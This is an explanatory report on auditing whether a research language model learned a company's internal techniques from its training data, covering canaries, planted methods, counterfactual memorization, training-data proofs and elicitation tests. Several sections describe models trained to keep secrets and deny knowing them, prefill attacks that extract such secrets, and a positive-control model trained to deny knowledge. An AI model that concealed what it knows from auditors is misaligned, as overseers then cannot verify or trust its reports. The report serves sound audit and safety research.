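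Exam questions gave the opposite result. Wei and colleagues planted reworded questions and answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and both models then answered the original questions no better than chance. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of ordinary text scored only 28 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A model that can barely answer such questions may be unable to apply a reworded answer, a limitation that a current research model wouldn't have.

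Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted texts about fictional entities into the pretraining data to learn how often a model needs to encounter a fact to learn it. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model gave to the facts and adjusted how often the texts would appear next. The texts made up about 0.012 percent of the training data. By the end, the model answered 25 percent of the related questions correctly. An auditor could use the same procedure to find a frequency at which the model learns some planted methods, which would show that the test can detect learning when it occurs.

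Their experiment on mathematical reasoning comes closer to testing for a technique, because it measured what the model could do. They replaced 0.09 percent of the training data with synthetic grade-school problems and compared the model with OLMo-2-1B, which other researchers had trained in nearly the same way without the insertions. The model trained on the problems did significantly better on new ones. It also did slightly better on problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on, and in one case found the shortest solution to an 11-step problem. However, the inserted problems came to 180 million tokens and each one demonstrated the skill, so they gave the model far more practice than forty memos describing a schedule would.

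### Techniques that no document states

A developer might remove every memo about the schedule but leave the records of the runs that used it. Each record gives the step at which the learning rate dropped and the final error. Together the records imply the rule, even though no single record contains it.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can make this kind of inference. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and cities labeled only with codes such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no training example identified it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so the model couldn't learn the answer from a close neighbor. After about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time. They could also answer questions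 that needed a second step, such as which food is typical of City 50337.

Another experiment used 19 simple arithmetic functions with meaningless names. The training examples gave only inputs and outputs, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. The models could then write a correct definition for most of the simpler functions and work backward from an output to an input. They struggled with functions that combined several operations. In a harder version, where the functions had no names, they did poorly but better than chance.

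GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. So if a developer checks run records by showing a model a sample and asking what technique the sample reveals, the model may miss a technique that another model could still learn from training on all the records. The researchers didn't let GPT-3.5 reason in writing about the examples, so current models would probably do better with a sample.

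GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. The researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to make such inferences in realistic settings, which would be much more complex. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about a current research model.

A model can also learn a technique from work that applies it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of inference, cites other researchers' finding that models can describe behaviors they were trained to display. A research model trained on transcripts in which staff always drop the rate at 80 percent might therefore be able to state the rule. To cover these cases, an auditor could add a third group of planted methods, whose documents contain only results or examples of use.

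### Behavioral canaries

These experiments all train models to predict text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring responses more likely. Here an internal document may appear only in the prompt, so that the model is never trained to reproduce it.

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes a test for outside auditors who want to know whether a company keeps its promise not to train on documents that users upload. The company lets users ask questions about their documents, and it keeps records that each consist of a document, a question, a response and a user's rating. If it honors its promise, it removes the document from each record before training.

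The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and adds to the question an instruction that links the marker to an odd style, such as a row of emoji or a signature in capital letters. The auditor then gives higher ratings to responses in that style, but only when the marker is present. If the company trains on the documents, its reward model, which learns to predict ratings, can learn this link. Reinforcement learning then passes some of this preference to the final model. If the company removes the documents, the marker isn't used in training.

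To test the final model, the auditor takes new documents, adds the marker to a copy of each and computes

score = average of [ log Pr(style | document with marker) − log Pr(style | document without marker) ]

For each of two tasks, Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models, half with the documents and half without. One percent of the examples contained the canary.

| Task | AUC | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 10% | 90% interval for that rate |
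|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.756 | 67% | 33–77% |
| Summarizing meetings | 0.762 | 60% | 43–71% |

The intervals are wide because there were only 50 models of each kind for each task. The effect was also small. The average score on the question-answering task was about 0.08 in natural-log units, so the marker made the odd style only about 8 percent more likely. The reward model's preference was much stronger, at 0.48, and reinforcement learning passed on roughly a sixth of it. The signal disappeared when the canary appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of examples.

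Chen and colleagues also planted random strings in the documents and looked for a rise in their probability. The AUC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They conclude that this kind of training doesn't cause verbatim memorization, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a model doesn't memorize strings in its prompt when training doesn't reward predicting them. A model might still memorize strings that appear in highly rated responses.

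For a research model, this means string canaries could detect nothing while the model's habits change. A good technique might also survive reinforcement learning better than a row of emoji. The emoji survive only if the rater is biased toward them, whereas a schedule that stabilizes training will score higher even with an unbiased rater, whenever the score depends on results. This is a conjecture, because Chen and colleagues tested only arbitrary styles, in models of about 2 billion parameters.

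### Training with and without the documents

Planted methods show how a training process treats documents of a certain kind. To find out what the real memos contributed, the developer can train the model again without them. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure for a single document x:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

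Accuracy is the share of tokens in the document that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before them. For each of three datasets, the researchers took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. For any given document, about 100 models had therefore trained on it and about 300 had not.

The measure filters out common knowledge. A press release printed in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A report about a suspended student scored 0.28. A routine notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the dataset contained many notices with almost the same text, so the models could predict this one without training on it.

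This property would mislead a developer who measured memos one at a time. If 40 documents describe the schedule, removing any one of them changes little, and each will have a low score even if the model has learned the schedule perfectly. The developer has to remove all the documents about the technique together and measure performance on tasks instead of accuracy on text:

contribution = average task score of models trained with all the documents − average task score of models trained with none of them

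Zhang and colleagues came closer to this with a second measure, counterfactual influence, which compares the same two groups of models on a text other than the one removed. The test for a technique changes both what the developer removes and what the auditor measures.

Comparing models trained with and without the documents is the most direct way to measure what the documents contribute. The comparison captures their effect by any route, including rewording and inference, and measures it in terms the developer cares about. A membership score tests for a trace of the memo's wording, and a planted method is only a stand-in for the real one.

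This comparison takes a lot of computing. Wei and colleagues needed 7,620 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, so training a pair of such models would take about ten days on 64 processors. Training 400 such models would take about 3 million GPU-hours, about 15 times as much as the whole *Hubble* project. One pair isn't really enough, because two training runs can differ by chance. As with shadow models, the comparison takes less computing if the documents are added only during fine-tuning.

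The developer also needs a complete list of the documents about the technique. Otherwise the control model may learn the schedule too, and the contribution will appear too small. Leaving out the whole archive avoids this problem but makes the control model worse at the company's research in general. With planted methods, the developer already has a complete list, provided nobody writes about them elsewhere.

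### Learning or rediscovery

A model won't produce a particular random nine-digit number unless it trained on it, but it might propose a good learning-rate schedule without having trained on the memo that describes it. Its training data may include a published paper with a similar schedule, or it may derive the schedule from general principles. Better techniques are more likely to be found in these ways, since there are usually reasons why they work. A model that proposes the memo's schedule may therefore have learned nothing from the memo.

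The problem already appears in the experiments on facts. In *Hubble*, models that had never trained on the invented biographies could often guess a person's nationality from the name alone, because the researchers had chosen realistic names. Treutlein and colleagues worried that a model might propose a function such as x + 14 regardless of its training, so they measured how often it gave one function's definition when asked about another and used that rate as the baseline.

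For a technique, the baseline has to be a model that matches the research model in everything except training on the memos. Suppose the research model puts the drop at 80 percent in 60 of 100 training plans. Without a control, the developer might attribute all 60 to the memos. If a matched model trained without them does the same in 45 plans, the memos account for only about 15. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) interprets counterfactual memorization the same way, treating a sequence as memorized only when there is a large gap between models trained with it and models trained without it.

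Last year's model is a poor control. It certainly never trained on this year's memos, but it also lacks a year of published research and general improvement, so anyone comparing the two models would attribute some of that progress to the memos. A competitor's model has the same defect, and its training data is usually unknown.

Planted methods are hard to invent because the model may discover them on its own. If a method is too natural, a strong model will find it unaided and use the planted methods and the controls equally often. If it is too arbitrary, it is effectively a canary, and the test no longer measures how the model learns useful content. One solution adapts the test with twin versions of a memo. The auditor invents two equally good methods for each problem and flips a coin to decide which one to document. With 20 such pairs, a model that learned nothing would prefer the documented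 method in 15 or more of them only about 2 percent of the time. A result that lopsided shows that the documents influenced the model's choice, but not that they made it better at the task, because it might have found the other method without them. To test for both, the auditor also needs some problems for which neither method appears in the training data.

### Knowledge a model does not volunteer

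A developer may train its research model to refuse questions about internal methods. The model can then refuse to discuss the schedule but still use it in every training plan. An auditor who relied on direct questions would wrongly record that the model hadn't learned the schedule.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model that use a secret but don't reveal it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but won't reveal what they say. The last answers questions as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The researchers confirmed with separate tasks that each model used its secret. They then gave the output of various elicitation methods to a smaller model, which had to guess the secret.

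The most effective methods made the model continue text that the auditor had started. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. These methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. They mostly failed for the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English word, but worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

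Cywiński and colleagues also used two tools to examine the models' intermediate calculations. The logit lens converts these calculations into predictions of the next word, while a sparse autoencoder breaks the calculations down into features that people can often interpret. Both tools helped the guesser, but less than prefilling did. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which leaves little for such tools to detect.

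The success rates need careful interpretation. The gender test has only two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time. For the encoded instructions, the guesser had five attempts and the researchers counted the best. In every test, the guesser knew what kind of secret to look for.

An auditor of a research model knows the technique in advance, which makes elicitation easier, but the prompts may give the answer away. A prompt that begins "The learning rate should drop after 80" practically supplies it. Even a neutral multiple-choice question describes the technique, and the model may be able to choose it on its merits without having memorized it. Auditors can check for this by using the same prompts for control methods, or on a model trained without the documents. Cywiński and colleagues ran such a check on their internal tools by applying them to the original models,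 before the secrets were added. The results generally didn't help the guesser, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

### What a model reveals in ordinary use

A model that reveals a secret under a prefill attack may never reveal it to an ordinary user. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model's capability to leak training data from its propensity to do so in ordinary use. Its framework, PropMe, measures capability by giving a model the beginning of a training document and checking how much of the rest it reproduces. It measures propensity with realistic prompts that share little wording with the training data. A search tool then looks for matches between the model's output and the full training collection, which is possible because the paper uses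 two models with public training data.

The models reproduced much more when given the beginning of a document than when given ordinary prompts, and their propensity scores were low overall. One model was made by training the other further, partly on Danish text. It had a lower capability and propensity to reproduce the original collection, so an audit done before such further training can overstate what the final model will reveal.

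The propensity score combines worst-case extraction and ordinary leakage in a way that doesn't suit trade secrets. If two models leak equally little in ordinary use, the one that leaks more under attack gets the lower score. Barmina and colleagues reason that this model could have leaked more and didn't. But a competitor who wants the schedule won't limit itself to ordinary prompts, so that model is the better target. Barmina and colleagues recommend that audits report both measurements, and a developer with secrets to protect should keep the two figures separate.

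The gap between capability and propensity could be much smaller for a technique than for a string, or even reversed. Ordinary users rarely want the exact text of a training document, so a model rarely has reason to reproduce it. But a user who asks for a training plan wants the best schedule the model can offer, and a helpful model may supply the memo's schedule without any attack. If the developer has also trained the model to refuse questions about internal methods, an ordinary request for a plan could reveal more than a direct question would.

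## Whether a clean audit can certify that a technique was not learned

Suppose a developer plants canaries among its internal documents, trains its research model on them and finds that the model has memorized none of the canaries. The developer wants to assure its board, or a partner whose methods appear in the documents, that the model did not learn the learning-rate schedule described there. Whether the audit supports this assurance depends on exactly what the developer claims.

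### The claim to be certified

A useful certificate would confirm that the internal documents have not made this model able to state or use technique T. This combines a claim about the model's abilities with a claim about where they came from. The certificate would still be true if the model could use T because it had worked it out from published papers.

Testing the claim requires a control model, trained in the same way but without any document about T. Let U(M, e) be the share of attempts in which model M states or uses T when an auditor applies elicitation method e. The claim is that, for every e,

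U(model trained with the documents, e) − U(control model, e) ≤ τ

The margin τ, a difference small enough for the developer to ignore, is needed because no finite test can show that the difference is exactly zero. "Every e" has to exclude methods that teach the technique, because enough fine-tuning on the schedule would make any model use the technique. It still includes every prompt, language and tool that a competitor might try.

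The canary audit shows only that n random strings ranked low in one model under one test. To conclude that the model did not learn a technique, the developer has to assume that the canaries are representative of the strings in the archive, that results for strings also hold for techniques, that other tests would have given the same result, and that whatever the auditor failed to extract is absent from the model.

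### From canaries to the archive

If training memorizes a share p of canaries of a certain kind, an auditor who plants n of them finds none memorized with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table applies the limit to an archive with 50,000 strings like the canaries.

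| Canaries, none memorized | 95% upper limit on the rate | Memorized strings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 7,000 |
| 64 | 4.6% | about 2,300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |

These limits assume that the test detects every memorized canary. If it detects only half of them, the limit for 300 canaries doubles to about 2 percent. The result also depends on the threshold for counting a canary as memorized. If a canary must rank first among 10,000 codes, the audit would be clean even if all 300 ranked second.

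The calculation also treats the canaries as independent, although they share one training run. Suppose one run in ten produces a model that memorizes every canary, and the other nine produce models that memorize none. The average rate is then 10 percent, but an audit of a single run comes out clean nine times in ten, however many canaries it uses. The limit can still hold for the particular model the developer audits and deploys, because each randomly drawn canary is a separate test of what that model memorized. This requires that the canaries do not affect one another, and the developer has to repeat the audit whenever it retrains the model. In practice canaries do affect one another, so the limit for 300 canaries describes strings that were trained alongside 299 others.

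Adding more canaries does not make them representative of the real documents, which were not drawn from the auditor's template. Even with a million canaries, the limit would apply only to invented memos that end in random codes. A better approach is to draw 300 real passages at random from the training files and check whether the model completes them. If it completes none, the 1 percent limit applies to real passages under that test. If it completes some, the auditor needs a control model to identify the ones that any model could have predicted. But a random sample is a poor way to check one technique. If 40 of the 50,000 documents describe the schedule, a sample of 300 has only a 21 percent chance of including any of them.

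### From strings to techniques

Training could easily fail to store a canary and still teach the model a technique, so finding no canaries is weak evidence that the model has retained little else. Random strings are the easiest content to detect, but they can be harder to learn than a technique. Nine random digits contain about 30 bits of information, and storing them helps the model predict nothing except the canary. By comparison, suppose the technique is to drop the learning rate at a particular point in a run. If there are 20 plausible points, specifying the right one takes only about 4.3 bits, and many documents may repeat it.

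Schwarzschild and colleagues think that alphanumeric codes may be reasonable stand-ins for social security numbers or addresses, but that it would be a bigger leap to assume that a model memorizes abstract facts about a person in the same way. Extending the assumption to techniques is an even bigger one, because a model can also apply a technique.

The best response is to plant invented techniques instead of strings. If the model learns none of them, the evidence at least concerns the right kind of content. But the sampling problem returns and is worse, because techniques take much more work to invent than codes. With 20 planted techniques and none learned, the upper limit is 14 percent, so the model could still have learned almost three of 20 real techniques. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the developer would need 300 invented techniques. At 30 documents each, that makes 9,000 documents,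 almost a fifth as many as in the archive. The invented techniques would also differ from the real ones, which staff kept using and wrote about at length because they worked.

### From one test protocol to the others

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that "low extraction risk under one protocol is insufficient evidence of low risk under another". In a small Qwen model, for instance, codes that appeared twice left a trace only when other codes in the same run appeared more often. An auditor who had planted every code twice might have reported that two appearances are safe.

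Canary audits, like most safety tests, cover only some of the possible cases, but they support weaker conclusions about the rest than a bridge test does. Engineers can certify a bridge after testing it under a few loads because a theory of structures predicts how it will behave under the others. No comparable theory exists for memorization, and even the direction of an effect can change. For example, placing a canary later in training can raise or lower its exposure, depending on the learning-rate schedule.

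Without a theory, the auditor has to test more conditions. Two ways of presenting the secret, three positions in training, three doses and two mixtures of other canaries already make 36 combinations. At 300 canaries each, that is 10,800 canaries, and some combinations need separate training runs. Schwarzschild and colleagues more practically ask auditors to check whether their conclusion holds under plausible alternatives. An auditor who does this can certify the result for the conditions checked. The certificate does not cover documents in the archive that fall outside those conditions, such as 500 weekly reports into which a team pasted the same table.

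### From failed extraction to absence

A failed extraction attempt shows only that one set of prompts did not work. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that other queries or decoding methods might recover codes that theirs did not, and the Gboard researchers similarly caution that stronger attacks might succeed where theirs failed.

Membership tests have the same weakness. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model further on several datasets, then applied an existing test that pools evidence across a whole dataset. The test detected only two of the five datasets they checked, although the model had trained on all five. An auditor who took the other three results as proof of absence would have been wrong about all three.

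Their own test, PRISM, looks for positive evidence that a model did not use a dataset. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a reference model that has certainly never trained on the dataset.
2. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the reference on the dataset, while also training it to imitate the target model's predictions. The copy approximates what the target would be like if it had trained on the data.
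3. The target, the reference and the copy each rank the documents by difficulty, using a refined Min-K% score.
4. If the target's ranking agrees significantly more with the reference than with the copy, the auditor concludes that the target did not train on the dataset.

In the main experiment, PRISM correctly cleared four Pythia models of using any of eight datasets, with p-values of at most 0.0002. It did not clear the further-trained model of using any dataset that model had trained on. This improves on treating a failure to detect training as proof that none occurred. But Shetty and colleagues also tried smaller reference models, of 70 and 160 million parameters. With either one, PRISM cleared the further-trained model of using three out of four datasets at the usual 5 percent threshold, although the model had trained on all four, so an auditor who chose the wrong reference would have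 issued false certificates.

PRISM also assumes that the model trained on all of a dataset or none of it, and its results became less stable with fewer than 150 documents, so forty memos about a schedule are too few. Even a correct negative result would show only that the model had not trained on the memos, not that it had not learned the technique.

A developer can test how informative a failed elicitation is with a positive control, a model that has certainly learned the technique and was then trained to hide it. If the auditor's methods can't elicit the technique from that model, their failure on the research model is little evidence that the research model never learned it. The failure is some evidence if the same methods nearly always succeed on the positive control.

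### How much a clean result should change a developer's mind

Mitchell and colleagues argue for audits because developers can have "increased confidence" that deploying a model will not expose sensitive information if it resists strong simulated attacks. They add that canaries resembling users' data can reassure those users that data like theirs is not vulnerable. They also write that in a real audit, models with almost perfectly identifiable canaries should be considered unsafe.

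Bad audit results are stronger evidence than good ones. If the model reproduces a random secret, the developer knows that the model memorized it, without assuming anything about other strings or other tests. For a technique, the developer also needs a control model to rule out the possibility that the model rediscovered the technique on its own, but one clear difference from the control is enough to refute a certificate that the technique was not learned.

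How much confidence a clean result adds depends on the test's sensitivity and on the probability, before the test, that the model had learned the technique. Sensitivity is the probability that the test would reveal a technique the model had learned. The table uses an assumed false-alarm rate of zero.

| Probability before the test | Sensitivity | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 67% |
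| 80% | 90% | 29% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |

For a schedule that the whole team discussed in documents used for training, 80 percent may be a reasonable prior probability that the model learned it. After a clean result from a test with 90 percent sensitivity, the probability is still 29 percent. For a technique known to three people, whose notes the developer removed before training, the same result might leave a probability of 1 percent.

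So the conclusions from Google and OpenAI do not conflict. Resisting a strong attack raises confidence, but a developer who knows the test's sensitivity for only one kind of canary doesn't know by how much. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and also recommend formal methods such as differential privacy. But those methods no longer give a useful limit on leakage when many documents describe the technique. The table suggests that the developer can gain more by controlling what goes into the training data, which lowers the first number.

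### Certifying the training data instead

If the training data contained no internal document that conveys T, the model can't have learned T from the internal documents. This argument doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions, but it requires a complete record of the training data and a reliable way to recognize every document that conveys T.

A developer can keep such a record by saving a list of training files with a cryptographic hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's exact contents. The developer may trust its own list, but a partner or regulator has no way to know that the model trained on those files and no others.

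To close this gap, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a "proof of training data". The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the verifier makes three kinds of check:

- The developer must calculate the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, from the hashes of all the training documents. Changing a single document changes the seed and therefore the entire order, so the developer can't easily make up a false dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
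- The verifier tests whether each checkpoint fits unusually well the documents that the model had supposedly just trained on. Models briefly overfit to recent data, so a made-up checkpoint lacks this trace.
- The verifier repeats short stretches of training that look suspicious and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The first two checks require about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training when the verifier tests 1 percent of the data. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the checks exposed several kinds of falsified record, including one that joined two separate training runs.

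These checks are much less effective against a few secret additions. The verifier can't look for traces of documents it doesn't know about, so it has to notice an unusual jump in the weights and repeat that part of the training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection. Forty memos of 1,000 tokens each would fill less than a tenth of one of the 18,000 batches in their experiment. Their method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. The verifier has to see the data and the weights, so a developer who wants to prove that it protected its secrets must show the verifier its internal documents.

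Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address some of these problems. Their software makes a signed record of every update, with fingerprints of the weights before and after and hashes of the data. It repeats randomly chosen updates to check that the stated data produces the stated change. A verifier can then ask whether a sample was used in training. The software detected added data more reliably than the method of Choi and colleagues. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

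The record does not prove that a small set of documents was absent. In the tests, the software repeated 1 percent of updates, so if a dishonest trainer put all forty memos into one update, that update would have a 1 in 100 chance of being repeated. By the same arithmetic as for canaries, a 95 percent chance of catching the trainer requires about 300 dishonest updates. Liu and Sharma focus on larger changes, of a size that researchers have found can corrupt a model, and detect those almost every time. Their practical version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the software that signs the record.

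A zero-knowledge proof would keep the documents private, because it lets a developer prove that it trained a model correctly on a fixed dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the data (*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, 2026). Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow, and cite one that takes up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters. The proof also wouldn't show whether the sealed dataset contains anything about the schedule.

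### Why the weights cannot settle the matter

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining a model's finished weights can't prove that a record, such as the memo, was never used in training, because different datasets can produce the same weights. They are writing about unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model.

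Each training step updates the weights using the average of the changes computed for the examples in a batch. A batch without the memo can have almost the same average as a batch with it, just as different sets of numbers can have the same mean. A dishonest developer could therefore leave the model unchanged and rewrite the training log, replacing each batch that contained the memo with a substitute. A verifier who recalculated each step would get the logged weights, within the small error that different hardware causes anyway. Thudi and colleagues prove that substitutes exist under certain conditions and find some in experiments on standard classifiers. They conclude that neither the weights nor a log of checkpoints can prove that a record was unused, and that an outsider can audit only the procedure that the developer followed.

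Choi and colleagues' method guards against forged logs by making the data order depend on every document. Replacing the memo would change the whole order, and the forged log would no longer match it. But this works only if the developer adopts the method before training, so it can't be applied to existing models.

The argument also affects only the half of the certificate about which documents are responsible for what the model can do, because the weights don't determine that. They do determine the abilities themselves, so two models with identical weights have identical abilities, whatever their histories. If an auditor can extract the schedule from the model, a competitor might be able to as well, and which dataset produced the weights makes little difference to the developer's secrecy.

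### Marker strings in practice

Developers can also label sensitive documents with a marker string and filter out every file that contains it. The best-known example is BIG-bench, a set of test tasks for language models published in 2022 by Google and many outside contributors. Its files carry a long random identifier and a notice asking developers to keep them out of training data. Compliance is voluntary and has been imperfect. Users have reported that some commercial models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, can recite the identifier.

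A model that recites a long random identifier has almost certainly trained on text that contains it, but that text may have been a web page about BIG-bench rather than the test questions. If someone copied the questions without the identifier, a model may have trained on them and still be unable to recite it.

Inside a company, markers are good at revealing a complete failure of the filter. If 600 labeled memos get into the training data, the model trains on the marker 600 times and will probably memorize it. One stray memo adds one copy, which may leave no detectable trace. The developer can learn more by giving each technique its own random marker and ranking it against random alternatives, as with a canary. A high rank would then show which technique got through. But a technique can also get into the training data without its marker. For example, an engineer who pastes two sentences from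 a memo into a chat is unlikely to paste the label as well.

### What a search of the training data misses

Searching for the text itself catches some unlabeled copies. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, needed documents that the model had never trained on. The study searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for passages of 40 or more words in common with its candidates, and replaced 156 candidates that had a match. Shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain, as the paper acknowledges. "Drop the learning rate after 80 percent of the run" is ten words long, so a search like this would miss the most important sentence in the memo even if it appeared word for word. A model can also complete a passage exactly when a search finds no copy in its training data, as *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained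 On* (2025) reports.

Text written by models is a growing part of the problem. Suppose an assistant with access to the memo writes code comments, meeting summaries and replies to staff. These may explain the schedule in new words, with no marker and no author the filter would recognize. An auditor could tell from the hashes in a training record that the files were used, but not that they convey the schedule. Mitchell and colleagues mention an even harder case, in which other researchers found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up the other model's preferences, even when the text is unrelated to them. Techniques may not spread this way, but if they did, reading the documents would not reveal it.

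A developer can filter documents by date or access instead of judging their content. Suppose staff first thought of the schedule in May. If the developer trains only on files from before May, starting from a model that also predates it, the model can't have learned the schedule from internal documents unless earlier notes already contained the idea. This is the closest thing to a certificate that a developer can get, but it leaves the research model without information about the company's recent work. A less drastic option is to exclude everything written by people or models with access to the project. This keeps more of the archive but requires the developer to know who had access.

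### An audit of twenty techniques

In an example with invented numbers, a developer fine-tunes a research model on 50,000 internal documents and wants to protect 20 techniques. Before training, a filter removes 600 documents that describe them. The developer then runs five tests.

1. **Canaries.** The auditor adds 300 invented memos, each ending in a random four-digit code, after filtering. They copy the timing and repetition of real memos.
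2. **Invented techniques.** The auditor writes 30 documents about each of 60 working methods and assigns the methods at random. Documents about 20 methods go into the archive before filtering, with descriptions added to the filter's list. Documents about another 20 go in after filtering. The last 20 methods are controls, and their documents stay out.
3. **Real techniques in ordinary work.** For each of the 20 real techniques, the auditor gives the model 50 tasks in which the technique would help, without mentioning it. A control model, trained without any documents from the projects concerned, does the same tasks. The developer trains each model three times to see how much results vary by chance.
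4. **Elicitation.** A separate team tries to bring out the real techniques with started answers, other languages and light fine-tuning on related problems. The team tries the same methods on a positive control, which trained on the 600 removed documents and then learned to deny knowing about them.
5. **Training record.** The developer saves a hash, date and author for every file, and notes which model wrote it if a person did not.

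The invented techniques first show how well the filter works. Suppose it catches 570 of the 600 documents about them that were added before filtering, or 95 percent. If documents on the real techniques are as easy to catch, and the filter removed 600 of those, then there were about 632 to begin with and about 32 are still in the training data.

Suppose the model uses 9 of the 20 methods whose documents skipped the filter, 1 of the 20 whose documents went through it, and 1 of the 20 controls. A gap as large as 9 to 1 would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so the test can detect learning, and the filter appears to prevent most of it. But 1 in 20 is consistent with a true rate as high as 22 percent, and at that rate the model would use four of the real techniques.

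Suppose the elicitation team recovers 18 of the 20 techniques from the positive control and none from the research model. The team's sensitivity is probably about 90 percent, and at least 72 percent with 95 percent confidence. These figures apply to a model trained on all 600 documents. A model trained on one or two stray documents about a technique may have learned it less well, and the team might miss it more often. The team could measure the difference with a second positive control trained on only two documents per technique.

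The table gives possible results, including some that would contradict this account, and what each would allow the developer to write.

| Result | What the developer may write |
|---|---|
| No canary ranks first among its 10,000 alternatives | "We estimate that this run fully memorized at most about 1 percent of codes presented like ours." |
| Ten canaries rank first | "The model memorizes random codes. We are treating passwords and account numbers in the archive as exposed." |
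| The model uses 9 unfiltered methods, 1 filtered method and 1 control | "The model learned invented techniques from unfiltered documents. With the filter, we detected no learning." |
| The model uses 1 method from each group | "We detected no learning, but have not shown that our test could detect it." |
| The model uses a real technique in 31 of 50 tasks and the control in 4, with similar results in repeated runs | "The model learned this technique from internal documents." |
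| Both models use a real technique in about 30 of 50 tasks | "The model can use this technique. We found no evidence that internal documents contributed." |
| Elicitation recovers nothing from the research model | "Methods that recovered 18 of 20 techniques from a model trained on the documents recovered none from this one." |
| The record is complete and the filter caught 95 percent of test documents | "The model trained only on the listed files. We estimate that about 30 of them describe a protected technique." |

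If the model learned a real technique from the documents, the developer has grounds to immediately restrict access to the model, find the documents that the filter missed, and retrain. The developer should also stop using the model to write training text for other models until it has retrained. If both models use a technique, retraining won't help, because a competitor's model may be able to work out the technique too.

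Even if every test gives the best result in the table, the developer cannot claim that the model has learned none of its sensitive techniques from internal documents. About 32 relevant documents were probably still in the training data, and the tests could have missed what the model learned from them. The developer can say that it removed an estimated 95 percent of the relevant documents and found no sign that the model had learned any of the 20 techniques from the rest, and that its elicitation methods miss about one technique in ten even when a model has learned it well.
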